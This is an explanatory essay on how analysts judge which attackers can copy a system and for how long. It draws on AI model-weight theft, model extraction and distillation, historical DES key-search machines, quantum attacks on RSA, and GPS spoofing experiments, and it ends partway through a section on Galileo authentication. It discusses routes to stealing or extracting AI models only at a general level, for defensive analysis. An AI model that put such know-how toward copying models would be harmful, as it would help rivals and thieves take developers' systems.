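# Assumptions about which adversaries can copy an AI system, and how long they hold

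## How an attacker's ability to copy a system is judged

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called *model weights*. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model, so its developer needs to protect the file from being copied, much as a bank protects its encryption keys. Because no protection works against everyone forever, security engineers use *capability judgements*, which are dated statements that a particular class of attackers can or cannot carry out a particular attack. Engineers rely on such judgements to choose the length of an encryption key, and AI developers rely on them to decide how heavily to guard their servers.

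In January 1996, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues advised businesses on how long their secret keys should be, and explained their reasoning, in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*. A key is a string of bits, and an attacker can copy it exactly by trying candidates until one decrypts a message. The group concluded that 90-bit keys would protect data for 20 years against the most serious attackers, which it took to be well-funded companies and government intelligence agencies. This judgement has the general form "attackers of kind A cannot copy system S before date D".

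That conclusion rests mainly on assumptions about the attacker's money, time and skill, with little mathematics. The group assumed a budget of $10 million to $300 million and calculated that a search for a 75-bit key would take about six years with the smallest budget and 70 days with the largest. Every added bit doubles the number of keys. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, it will double a little over 13 times in 20 years, so the group added roughly 14 bits to the 75 and rounded up. Skill determines which hardware the attacker can use. A hobbyist uses programmable chips from a shop, while an organisation with engineers can design its own chip, which costs $10 and tests 200 million keys a second.

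The attacker's access is easier to overlook. The calculation supposes that the attacker has the encrypted message, knows the cipher, and can read the message only by trying keys. It also supposes that the cipher has no mathematical shortcut. Blaze and colleagues admit that there is "no definitive way" to establish this, and add that cryptographers regard the assumption as rash. The last consideration is whether the attacker would be willing to make the attempt. Even with the $300 million machine, recovering a 75-bit key would cost about $19 million, and the machine would find only five a year. An attacker could recover such a key, but nearly all secrets wouldn't be worth the expense.

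Judgements about AI systems have the same parts, though some are often left unstated. When Anthropic strengthened the protections for its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025, it described the new standard as "suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers", which specifies an attacker class but no date D.

RAND (2024), an American research institute, asked experts how feasible various routes to stealing model weights were for five classes of attacker. Each score estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed, taking into account whether the weakness exists in the target, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to go ahead given the cost and risk. A low score can therefore mean that the attacker is unable to steal the weights, or able but uninterested. A score that is low for lack of interest can go out of date sooner, because an attacker may need years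 to build skill but could become interested within a week if the model turns out to be valuable. The scores also don't show the chance of success over repeated attempts. If, hypothetically, one attempt had a 5% chance of success, twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Access and time can also substitute for each other. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) considers a rival who wants to train a model on a better model's answers. It assumes that the rival is in a hurry and that a single account sending all the questions would attract attention, so the rival spreads them over $K$ accounts with at most $T$ questions each. Normally that yields $K \times T$ independent answers. Under the simplest version of the proposed defence, which does not take users' questions into account, every account receives the same output on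 its $t$-th visit, so the rival effectively has only $T$ examples. The paper's bound on how much worse the trained model does on new data than on its training data then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, or 10 for 100 accounts. A patient rival can raise $T$, so the protection depends on the rival being in a hurry.

### Ways of copying

"Copying an AI system" covers several quite different activities, and forging a signal that proves where something came from is different again.

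| Way of copying | What the attacker needs | What the attacker ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model weights | A route to the files | An exact copy |
| Model extraction | Many queries, and methods for working back from the answers | Some or all of the parameters, or a close match to the behaviour |
| Distillation | Many outputs, and another model to train on them | A functional copy |
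| Independent construction | Data, computing power and researchers, with no access to the original | A functional copy |
| Forgery of a signal | A way to produce what the checker accepts | False proof of origin |

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Someone who steals the weights pays only to run the model, whereas a competitor who builds an equal model independently must also pay to train it. However, security on the original developer's servers does not slow that competitor down. A developer may therefore be right that nobody can steal its model before next year, but someone else could still have an equally good one by then.

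A model remains useful after someone copies it, although its owner loses exclusivity. But a signature, a satellite signal or a *watermark* (a hidden statistical pattern in generated text or images) is useful only because outsiders can't produce it. Once they can, a checker has reason to doubt the genuine ones as well. A forger doesn't need to reproduce the system that made the signal, only to produce a signal that the checker accepts.

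### Exact and functional copies

An *exact copy* has the same parameters, key or signal as the original. A *functional copy* is a different system that does the same job about as well. The distinction hardly arises for keys, because a nearly correct key decrypts nothing. It matters a great deal for neural networks, and there are useful stages between the two.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out these stages for classifiers, which assign each input $x$ to a category. Here $O$ is the original and $\hat{O}$ is the copy.

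- *Exact extraction* means that $\hat{O}$ and $O$ have the same architecture and the same weights.
- *Functional equivalence* means that $\hat{O}(x) = O(x)$ for every possible input, whatever the weights inside.
- *Fidelity* is the probability that the two agree on inputs drawn from some chosen distribution, mistakes included.
- *Task accuracy* is the probability that $\hat{O}$ gives the correct answer, whether or not $O$ does.

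For many common kinds of network, someone who can only send queries cannot recover the exact weights. A ReLU neuron, a widely used type, passes positive values through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling all its incoming weights and its bias, then halving its outgoing weights, therefore changes the weights but not the network's behaviour. The same is true for any positive factor, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same answers, and no number of queries can identify the developer's set. An exact copy requires access to the weight file or some other view of the network's internals.

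Jagielski and colleagues prove that, for some small networks, an attacker needs on the order of $p^k$ queries to reach functional equivalence, where $p$ is the number of values an input feature can take and $k$ grows with the width of the network. For 8-bit image pixels $p$ is 256, so with $k = 10$ the attacker needs about $10^{24}$ queries, which is infeasible. The proof relies on a network that hides a non-zero output in at most $p^{-k}$ of the input space, which the attacker has to find. A thief who wants a working image classifier doesn't care about one input in $10^{24}$. The theorem therefore supports the claim that some networks cannot be copied perfectly through queries, but it is almost no evidence that they cannot be copied well enough to sell.

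An attacker may also want a copy for reconnaissance, such as looking for inputs that fool the original. The copy then needs to reproduce the original's errors, so one that is more accurate than the original is less useful. Evidence that rivals can match a model's test scores is therefore poor evidence that they can reproduce its errors. A judgement about whether an attacker can copy a system is hard to check later unless it specifies the kind of copy and its intended use.

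### Total cost, marginal cost and missing evidence

Suppose a company buys the $10 million machine from the 1996 calculation to break DES, the American standard cipher at the time, which had 56-bit keys. The machine finds a key every six minutes on average, or about 263,000 keys over a working life of three years. Dividing $10 million by 263,000 gives $38 per key, the figure that Blaze and colleagues give. Both $10 million and $38 are correct costs of breaking the cipher. The first is the total cost for a newcomer who wants one key, and the second is the average cost per key over the machine's life. For someone who already owns the machine, even $38 is too high, because it includes a share of the purchase price, which the owner has already paid. The *marginal cost*, meaning the added cost of one more attack, is just electricity and staff.

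State intelligence services keep a stock of attack tools and use them repeatedly, so the price of a tool overstates what each attack costs them. RAND gives the example of a method of running code through the Chrome browser, estimated to cost $500,000 to buy or develop, and warns that such figures mislead when applied to attackers who reuse their tools. A defender therefore can't assume that these attackers will ignore a target worth less than the tool's price.

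Smartcard certification rates how hard it is to extract the secret key from a card's chip, which is how attackers clone the card. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives each attack points for elapsed time, expertise, inside knowledge, number of sample cards and equipment. Evaluators add the points for "identification", which means devising the attack and showing that it succeeds, to those for "exploitation", which means repeating it on another card by following written instructions. In an example from Thiebeauld (2015), a laboratory extracts an encryption key by statistical analysis. The first attack takes up to a month and requires an expert, critical inside information and specialised equipment, so it scores 17 points. The repeat takes less than a day and requires only a proficient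 attacker with public information, so it scores 9. On the scale that the industry body GlobalPlatform (2026) reproduces, the total of 26 falls in the range from 25 to 30, which means that the card resists attackers of "moderate" potential. Resistance to "high" potential starts at 31.

The sum of the two numbers rates the effort of doing the whole attack from scratch. The 9 alone rates the second attacker's effort. It may be too low, because ENISA assumes that the first attacker shares everything, and notes that rival criminal gangs might not. The repeat scores zero in one case, when the first attack reveals a master key that every card shares. Stolen model weights seem very similar. The first thief may have needed years of preparation, but once the file is public, the next user only needs to download it and have the hardware to run it.

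The absence of known cases is weak evidence that an attack is impossible, although defenders often rely on it, because successful attacks can stay secret. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that five thefts have succeeded and each had a 10% chance of coming to light. The probability that the public knows of none is $0.9^5$, or 59%. Since a clean record is this likely even after five successes, and certain if the attack is impossible, seeing one should move an open-minded observer only slightly. The absence of known cases is stronger evidence when an attacker gains nothing without showing the result, as with a forged signal that somebody has to present to a checker. Sometimes there are no known cases because nobody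 has tried the attack, which is evidence about attackers' willingness but not their ability.

### Protection periods and Mosca's inequality

How long the protection has to last depends on what it protects. In ENISA's comparison of two cards, the first holds only its own keys, which the operator deactivates within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. The second holds keys that the whole system shares, so an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. The same laboratory result can therefore count as "not practical" for one card and as a serious break for the other. Blaze and colleagues similarly noted that a funds transfer is exposed only briefly, while a company's strategic plans need a few years of secrecy and medical records may need a lifetime.

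The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the timing problem into one line. Let $x$ be the *protection period*, the number of years for which the material must stay uncopied. Let $y$ be the number of years needed to replace the present protection with a better one, and $z$ the number of years until attackers can defeat the present one. If

$$x + y > z,$$

it is already too late. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, had in mind the quantum computers that would one day break the public-key encryption then in use, and argued that systems meant for long-term confidentiality should move to new methods soonest.

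The values $x$ and $y$ are added because material keeps receiving the old protection until the replacement is complete. Suppose, for illustration, that $x = 3$, $y = 1$ and $z = 2$, all in years. A message encrypted on the last day before the changeover, one year from now, must stay secret until year 4. An attacker who recorded it can read it from year 2, so it is exposed for two years. Even with an instant replacement ($y = 0$), the sum is still 3, and a message sent today is exposed for one year. To be safe with these values, the defender would have had to start the replacement two years ago and finish it a year ago.

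The inequality assumes that an attacker can collect material now and exploit it later, so it fits some kinds of copying better than others. The assumption holds for recorded messages and for distillation, where a rival can store a model's answers and train on them later. It fits the theft of weights less well. If nobody has taken the file yet, security improvements made next year will protect it along with newer files, so the defender mainly needs to know whether $y$ is smaller than $z$. If a thief already holds an encrypted copy, $x$ matters again. The least certain term is nearly always $z$, because $x$ and $y$ depend largely on the defender, while $z$ is itself a judgement about capability, with all the weaknesses described above.

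### Wrong from the start, or expired

When an attacker copies a system that experts had judged safe, sometimes the experts were wrong, and sometimes they were right about the attackers of their day but attackers have since changed.

A judgement was wrong when made if anyone in the named class, with the stated access and budget, could have carried out the attack at that time. If the attack became possible only after something changed, the judgement was right but has expired. ENISA expects to revise its own tables from time to time because computing power increases, tools become cheaper and easier to get, and new tools appear. RAND likewise limits its scores to current feasibility. A judgement with an end date also makes a claim about the future, which can be wrong even if the claim about the present is right. If computing power had doubled every nine months after 1996 instead of every 18,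 the 90-bit recommendation would have expired in about ten years instead of 20, even though its account of 1996 was correct.

It can be unclear whether a judgement about attackers was true when it was made. Suppose a mathematician publishes a shortcut against a 90-bit cipher in 2005 that would have worked just as well in 1996. A 1996 judgement that attackers could not break the cipher was true, by luck, if no attacker knew of the shortcut then, but false if an intelligence agency had secretly found it. Outsiders may never learn which was the case. RAND describes states that used new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

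The two failures also call for different precautions. A defender can plan for expiry by adding a margin, as Blaze and colleagues did when they added 14 bits to the key length to allow for 20 years of cheaper computing. Forecasting prices does not help against a shortcut that already exists. For that, they reported that many cryptographers recommended the cruder remedy of making keys at least twice as long as the calculated minimum.

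## The DES and RSA ciphers and the price of an attack

Whoever recovers a secret key has an exact copy of it and can do anything with it that its owner can, including reading and forging the owner's messages. Diffie and Hellman's *Privacy and Authentication* (1979) explains that a receiver can guard against impostors by accepting only messages encrypted with the right key. An attacker who has recovered the key also passes this check.

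In the 1970s cryptographers argued over what such a copy would cost. The cipher was DES, which IBM designed and the US National Bureau of Standards adopted in 1977 for unclassified government data. A DES key has 64 bits, but eight of them are used only to detect errors in entering the key. The other 56 are secret, so there are $2^{56}$ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. To search them exhaustively, an attacker takes a piece of text in both its original and encrypted forms, encrypts the original under one key after another, and stops when the result matches the encrypted form. This takes $2^{55}$ trials on average. Attackers can often get such pairs of texts because much of a business form is predictable, and the Bureau accepted that they would have them.

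An attacker can try each key independently, so twice as many chips finish the search in half the time. The safety of DES therefore depended largely on what fast chips cost and who could buy them.

### The argument over who could afford the machine

In August 1976 the Bureau asked 20 experts from industry, universities and government how soon anyone could build a machine to find DES keys. Meissner (1976) recorded the discussion in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*. The Bureau's own DES hardware would have taken about 17,000 years to try every key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford University, proposed a machine with a million chips, each testing one key per microsecond. It would try all $2^{56}$ keys in 20 hours and take 10 hours to find a key on average. They estimated that it would cost $20 million, or about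 $5,000 per key, which implies finding about 4,000 keys over four and a half years of continuous running. They expected the cost per key to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years, and published their argument in the journal *Computer* in June 1977.

Much of the disagreement was about the chips. With the technology of the day, two manufacturers could make chips that took 40 and 160 microseconds per key. At 40 microseconds, a ten-hour search would need 40 times as many chips, pushing the cost from $20 million towards $800 million. Diffie answered that a newer process, silicon-on-sapphire, was fast enough. Hillis, of the chipmaker Motorola, thought that only RCA could supply so many chips of that type, and not for another four or five years.

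The workshop estimated that its own version of the million-chip machine would cost $72 million, including $50 per chip and $20 million for making and testing the circuit cards. The group thought nobody could finish it before 1990 and gave it a 10 to 20% chance of success. It was more confident about slower machines, and gave a 70% chance to one that would cost $4 million and take nine years to try every key. Yet the participants who had studied chip technology said, with 80% confidence, that by about 1986 a $10 chip would test a key in half a microsecond. A million of those chips would cost $10 million and run twice as fast as Diffie and Hellman's machine, although development and the rest of the hardware would cost extra. Nobody disagreed with the trends in the summaries when the chairman asked for objections.

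The argument continued at a second workshop that September, which Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977) summarised in *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*. Tuchman, of IBM, put the cost of a key-search machine at ten times Hellman's figure. He expected it to find one key a day and to arrive no earlier than 1981, and he thought it probably wouldn't work. He said IBM had no intention of building one, and he didn't believe anyone would try. Hellman thought exhaustive search was already practical.

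They were partly talking about different attackers. Diffie had told the August workshop that his main worry was the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, which had the means to have such a machine built. Tuchman's prediction that nobody would be willing to try is much more plausible for companies than for the NSA. Hillis had pointed out that a supplier would look very carefully into an order for a million chips, which would hinder a criminal but hardly a government agency. The September meeting concluded more narrowly that a 56-bit key was "adequate at present for business applications".

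The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reported that the NSA had also convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient, but had not tampered with the design. The overwhelming majority of the scientists whom the committee consulted thought DES more than adequate for its intended data for at least five to ten years, or until sometime between 1983 and 1988 at the earliest.

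### From paper designs to a working machine

*Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) gives a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Wiener used only mature technology, to avoid the guesses about future chips that had divided the 1976 workshop. Richard Clayton, who compiled a history of such designs, adds that the design work would cost about $0.5 million, after which $0.1 million would buy a machine that took 35 hours per key. An attacker starting without a design would therefore have paid about $0.6 million for the small machine, or $1.5 million for one ten times as fast.

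The two earliest public searches used no special machine. The first took five months and the second 39 days, CBS News reported in *Secret Code Quickly Cracked*, with many ordinary computers sharing the work over the Internet. The publisher O'Reilly says these efforts involved up to 22,000 volunteers and more than 50,000 processors. None of the 1976 designs allowed for attackers like these, who needed hardly any budget because they already owned the computers.

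In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, built a machine to search for DES keys in less than a year for under $250,000. In July, EFF announced that the machine had found a key after 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second. It had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys, and an average search at that speed would have taken 4.7 days. By January 1999 the machine and volunteers' computers together were testing 240 billion keys a second, and they found another key in just under 23 hours (EFF, 1999), compared with an average of about 42 hours at that speed.

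Because twice the money buys roughly twice the speed, one can convert each price into that of a machine with a ten-hour average:

| Date | Machine | Price | Average search | Price for a ten-hour average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Diffie and Hellman's proposal | $20 million | 10 hours | $20 million |
| 1976, for 1990 | The workshop's version | $72 million | 10 hours | $72 million |
| 1993 | Wiener's design | $1 million, plus design costs | 3.5 hours | $350,000, plus design costs |
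| 1998 | EFF's working machine | Under $250,000 | 4.7 days | Under $2.8 million |

The only machine in the table that anyone built may have cost up to eight times as much per unit of speed as Wiener's design from five years earlier. A small group building a single machine can't expect the savings of a large order, but the gap is also a reason for some caution about price estimates for machines that were never built.

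Hellman had told the September workshop that the cost of a calculation was falling tenfold every five years. Working backwards at that rate from Wiener's design gives about 1984 as the year when $20 million could first have bought a ten-hour machine, while starting from EFF's machine gives about 1994. These estimates are crude, but both suggest that Diffie and Hellman's date of 1976 was between eight and 18 years too early. Their forecast of $50 per key by 1986 was also early. The calculation by Blaze and colleagues that put the figure at $38 appeared in 1996.

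The scientists the Senate committee consulted seem to have been right about the first five years. Whether they were right about all ten, against an attacker with $20 million, depends on which machine we judge by. An intelligence agency could also have secretly built one earlier.

DES was still a government-approved cipher when EFF publicly broke it. In his foreword to EFF's book about the machine it used, Diffie (1998) predicted that DES would remain in use for decades despite its shortcomings, because organisations worldwide had invested so heavily in DES equipment.

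### Turning a falling price into a date

A tenfold fall in five years is a halving about every 18 months, since $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ and $5/3.3 \approx 1.5$. Hellman's 1976 rate therefore matches the one Blaze, Diffie and colleagues used 20 years later to advise businesses on key lengths.

At this rate each extra bit makes the attacker wait another 18 months for cheaper computing, so adding $b$ bits buys

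$$t = 1.5\,b \text{ years}$$

against an attacker whose budget stays the same. Twenty years takes the 14 bits that Blaze and colleagues added, so a cipher that was just strong enough with 56 bits would have needed 70.

DES could have had more than half of those bits without a longer key if its eight error-detecting bits had also been secret. A search would then have taken 256 times as much work, which is worth 12 years. The average search on EFF's machine would have taken 3.3 years instead of 4.7 days.

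Diffie and Hellman wanted a key of 128 to 256 bits. Diffie argued that this would cost little, because only about 20% of a DES chip's logic gates depended on the key. Hillis thought 56 bits was about the most manufacturers could fit on one chip, and that a longer key might delay production by one or two years. By the formula, the 72 extra bits of a 128-bit key would have added 108 years of protection. No growth rate can be relied on for that long, but even a small part of the gain would have outweighed a two-year delay.

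By the same reasoning, an attacker with $r$ times as much money can mount the same attack $1.5\log_2 r$ years earlier. The date when DES stopped being safe therefore depended on the attacker's budget. If the NSA was willing to spend $20 million, which is 80 times EFF's budget, it could break DES about nine and a half years before the civil liberties group could.

The effect of a mathematical shortcut can also be measured in years. DES has a symmetry: flipping every bit of both the text and the key flips every bit of the encrypted result. An attacker who can obtain encryptions of a text and of its flipped version can therefore rule out two keys with a single trial. This saves nearly half the work, or about one bit, which brings the attack forward by 18 months. The participants in the September workshop did not consider a loss of one or two bits significant, and by consensus set the threshold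 for concern at eight to ten bits. That corresponds to 12 to 15 years, so a shortcut could have used up the cipher's whole expected life without reaching the threshold.

No such shortcut invalidated the estimates for DES. Analytic attacks had improved by the 1990s, but Wiener still considered exhaustive search the most practical method, so forecasts depended mainly on the price of hardware.

### RSA and the size of a quantum computer

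The forecasts for RSA have changed for a different reason. In this cipher, a key's owner publishes a large number $N$, the product of two secret primes. Other people use $N$ to encrypt messages to the owner or to check the owner's signatures. Anyone who can factor $N$ into the two primes can calculate the private key, then decrypt and sign as the owner. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently.

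A quantum computer stores information in qubits. Physical qubits are noisy, so engineers have to combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. These estimates use the number of physical qubits to measure how large a machine an attacker would have to build, much as the estimates for DES used the machine's dollar price.

Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that a machine with 20 million noisy qubits could factor a 2048-bit $N$ in eight hours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, lowered the requirement to under a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. Both estimates assume the same hardware: a square grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, one error per thousand operations, a microsecond for each round of error correction, and ten microseconds for the control system to react. Nobody had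 built a machine of either size, and the reduction in qubits came entirely from better methods.

Part of it came from arithmetic. Shor's algorithm multiplies numbers modulo $N$, keeping only the remainder after dividing by $N$. According to Gidney, people widely assumed that this would take at least $n$ logical qubits for an $n$-bit $N$, because the intermediate results are $n$ bits long. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher avoided storing any $n$-bit intermediate value by doing the multiplications modulo many small primes and then adding up the results. Gidney's version, which uses 22-bit primes in one example, keeps only the leading bits of the sum. Dropping the other bits introduces errors, which would grow out of control in a long chain of multiplications but accumulate slowly in a sum. Each extra bit kept roughly halves these errors.

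The 2024 method reduced the requirement from slightly more than $3n$ logical qubits in 2019 to slightly more than $0.5n$, or from about 6,200 to a little over 1,000. But it raised the number of Toffoli gates, a basic logic operation, from 3 billion to 2 trillion. Gidney then cut the number of gates more than a hundredfold. He also saved physical qubits by storing idle logical qubits more compactly and by using less space to prepare the special quantum states that Toffoli gates consume.

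The new attack may not use less machine time in total. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million, though Gidney's figures are upper limits, so the true total may be lower. The attacker can now use a machine one-twentieth the size by waiting longer. A week is short enough for someone who wants to forge signatures with a key that stays in use for years.

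The estimated number of qubits needed for an attack fell twentyfold in six years, or by half about every 17 months. This is similar to the rate for computer chips, but probably only by coincidence. Chip prices fell through steady improvements across an industry, whereas the qubit estimates fell because of a handful of papers, and the next one could appear next month or never. These estimates also cover only the smallest published attack, and smaller ones may exist.

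Longer keys also help much less here than they did for DES. Gidney and Ekerå's method needs about $3n$ logical qubits and $0.3n^3$ Toffoli gates for an $n$-bit key, so doubling the key from 2048 to 4096 bits requires about twice as many logical qubits and eight times as many gates. Doubling a 56-bit DES key to 112 bits would have multiplied the work of an exhaustive search by $2^{56}$. RSA users therefore can't gain decades of protection by adding a few bits. They have to move to a different kind of cipher, which takes time, as Diffie's remarks about DES equipment suggest.

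If quantum hardware keeps improving, the lower qubit count shortens one term in Mosca's inequality, the time until attackers can break the present cipher, but not the time needed to replace that cipher. A new cipher doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. But a forger needs a quantum computer while receivers still accept the old key, so owners who retire their RSA keys before attackers have one are safe from new forgeries.

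## The civil GPS signal and the falling cost of a forgery

The civil signals of the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite navigation system, carry no signature, so a forger doesn't have to recover a private key, as they would to forge an RSA signature. A civil receiver accepts any signal in the right format, and the forger only needs a transmitter that can produce one.

Each GPS satellite continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light $c$ to get a distance. If satellite $i$ is at position $s_i$, the receiver is at $r$ and its clock is wrong by $b$, the measured distance is

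$$\rho_i = |s_i - r| + c\,b.$$

The receiver must solve for four unknowns (three coordinates and its clock error), so it needs at least four satellites. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a signal that arrives a microsecond late makes the satellite seem 300 metres further away. Whoever controls the arrival times therefore controls the position and time the receiver reports.

The Volpe Center's *Vulnerability Assessment of the Transportation Infrastructure Relying on the Global Positioning System* (2001), which the US Department of Transportation commissioned, explains why outsiders can imitate civil GPS signals. The signal format is public, which helped create a large market for receivers but also lets a forger look up exactly what to transmit. The signal is also very weak at the ground. It lies below the background noise until the receiver processes it, so a small transmitter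 nearby can overpower it. The US military encrypts its own GPS signal, so a forger without the key can't predict it.

Engineers call forgery *spoofing* and distinguish it from *jamming*, where the attacker drowns out the signal and the receiver loses its position. Jamming was already cheap in 2001, when the Volpe Center estimated that people with basic technical skills could build a small jammer for less than $1,000. It also estimated that a one-watt jammer on an aircraft could stop receivers within 85 km from finding the satellites. Humphreys (2010), in *Spoofing Civil GPS-Based Timing*, told a US government advisory board that spoofing is harder and costs more. It usually targets a single receiver, whose user doesn't know that anything is wrong. A false signal that misleads a nearby receiver can also jam others much further away.

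### Who could forge the signal in 2001

The Volpe Center reported that foreign groups were interested in building devices to spoof the civil signal, but it knew of no such device. It thought spoofing less likely than jamming, partly because a spoofer usually affects only one user.

This was weak evidence about what attackers could do. The same document mentions that US government tests had fooled some civil receivers and that the necessary components were on sale. It also criticizes the lack of public information about what a spoofer made from commercial parts could achieve.

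In 2002, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States spoofed a receiver by connecting a GPS simulator, which manufacturers use to test receivers, to an amplifier and an antenna. *GPS Spoofing* (Schneier, 2008) relays an account of a test at Los Alamos that worked at up to 4,586 feet (1.4 km), despite buildings and power lines in the way. If we read the 2001 statement to mean that nobody could forge the signal, it was almost certainly wrong from the start about well-equipped laboratories, though much more plausible about amateurs.

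### Three grades of forger

By 2008 GPS manufacturers still weren't very worried. Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Spoofing Threat*, informally asked four makers of high-quality receivers, who knew about spoofing but doubted that it was serious and had added no defences. The researchers divided possible attacks into three grades:

| Grade | Equipment | Cost in 2008 | Defence |
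|---|---|---|---|
| Simplistic | A GPS simulator | Up to $400,000 to buy, or under $1,000 a week to rent | Software that notices a sudden jump in the receiver's time |
| Intermediate | A portable device that also receives the real signals | About $1,500 in parts, plus the software | Several antennas, which show that all the signals come from one place |
| Sophisticated | Several portable devices working in step | More than the intermediate attack, with one device for each antenna on the target | Cryptographic authentication |

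A simulator's signals aren't normally synchronized with those of the real satellites, so they disrupt the receiver in a way that software could detect. The portable device receives the real signals and produces false ones that match them. It gradually raises the power of the false signals until the receiver tracks them, and only then starts to shift the reported position. Humphreys and colleagues thought the simulator was the greatest near-term threat, because anyone could rent one, and the portable device the greatest long-term threat. Nobody sold such a device, so they built one to find out how hard it was.

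They could not legally transmit on the GPS frequency, so they tested the device with a recording of six real satellite signals. The device produced a false version of each signal. The team mixed these digitally with the recording and fed the result to a receiver of its own design. In their example, the false signal took control of a receiver channel in about 30 seconds. The test was good evidence that cheap hardware could generate convincing signals, but it avoided the practical difficulties of using antennas in the open air. The group later tried an improved version on other civil receivers, through cables or inside shielded enclosures, and according to Wesson, Shepard and Humphreys, none of them resisted the false signals.

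The $1,500 covers only the parts, and most of the cost was labor. Three experienced developers each spent about 40 hours writing the additional software, and the receiver program they extended had taken hundreds of hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, the additional software alone cost $12,000, eight times as much as the parts. However, software costs almost nothing to copy. Humphreys recounts that Logan Scott, a satellite navigation researcher, had already warned that a spoofer would be difficult to build, but that hackers with little skill could download one and run it.

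Wesson and colleagues found no published work on the sophisticated attack. They think this is probably because the intermediate attack had worked every time, so nobody needed a better one.

### The yacht in the Mediterranean

*Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, by Bhatti and Humphreys, describes a June 2013 test of a portable spoofer on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht whose crew had invited Humphreys's group aboard. From the upper deck, the group transmitted false signals towards the ship's GPS antennas above the bridge, while a separate antenna recorded the ship's true position.

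The researchers first made the yacht appear to drift sideways at half a metre per second, as if an ocean current were pushing it. The captain steered to correct the apparent drift, which took the yacht off its real course. At that speed the false drift reaches 200 metres in about seven minutes. The researchers then increased the speed to two metres per second and held the offset once it reached 700 metres, leaving the yacht on a track parallel to the one on its display. UT Austin, the researchers' university, says the spoofing set off no alarms on the yacht's navigation equipment, whereas jamming would have.

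Bhatti and Humphreys had also designed a detector that compares the GPS position with the one expected from the ship's compass and speed. They ran it on the recorded data five times, starting its checks at a different time in each run. It caught the fast stage before the offset reached 700 metres in four runs, but missed the slow stage in all five because the drift looked too much like a current. They doubt that any detector using the usual navigation sensors could reliably catch such a subtle attack in time.

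The researchers had much better access than most attackers would, because they were on board with the crew's consent and close to the antennas. The test shows that false signals can steer a ship without alerting its equipment, but not that a stranger could easily do the same from another vessel. Bhatti and Humphreys knew of no confirmed malicious attack of this kind when they wrote their account.

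### Cheap radios

A *software-defined radio* can transmit many kinds of signal, depending on the program that controls it. In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018) used one to build a GPS spoofer that fitted in a small box. The spoofer cost about $223, including $175 for the radio, and used free software to generate the signals.

With permission from the local radio authority, the researchers tested the box after midnight in a car park in Chengdu, China, with the box in one car and a phone in another. The box took over the phone's position in every trial at distances up to 40 metres, but failed in a fifth of the trials at 50 metres and in all of them at 60. Takeovers lasted between 35 and 62 seconds on average.

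Drivers can easily notice a false position if the navigation app tells them to turn where there is no road. Zeng and colleagues therefore wrote a program that looks for false positions whose directions fit the real roads. For 600 recorded taxi trips in Manhattan and Boston, it found an average of 1,547 possible false routes per trip. The researchers then asked 40 people in the United States and China to drive in a simulator, telling them it was a usability test, and 38 followed the false directions to the wrong destination. The rate on real roads could be lower, because these drivers were in a simulator and had no reason to be suspicious. The researchers also limit their claim to people driving in places they don't know well.

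The $223 spoofer overpowers the real signals, and Zeng and colleagues say that a smooth takeover still needs expensive specialised equipment, so its price isn't directly comparable with the $1,500 that the portable device cost ten years earlier. It is fairer to compare the cheap spoofer with the simulator. The purchase price fell by a factor of about 1,800 from that of the most expensive simulator. But someone who needed a simulator for only a week could already rent one for under $1,000 in 2008, so their cost fell by a factor of less than five. The small size and free software probably mattered more than the fall in price.

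In 2001, it was probably about right to believe that civil GPS was too hard for an amateur with a few hundred dollars to forge. By 2018 at the latest, that was no longer true, because people wanted cheap, flexible radios for other purposes. A supplier might have questioned an order for the million chips in a DES-breaking machine, but has no reason to question an order for one hobby radio.

By July 2025 false signals were a routine problem in some regions. Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* (2025) reports that a growing number of users, including some in civil aviation, had position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without realising it. It names the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. The article is promoting a new defence, so its description of the threat calls for some caution. These incidents also don't show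 that amateurs are responsible. The $223 device failed at 60 metres, so anyone affecting aircraft across a region is probably using far more powerful equipment.

### Galileo's delayed keys

The defence is Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), a service of Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system. It lets a receiver check that the navigation data, such as the satellites' positions, came from Galileo.

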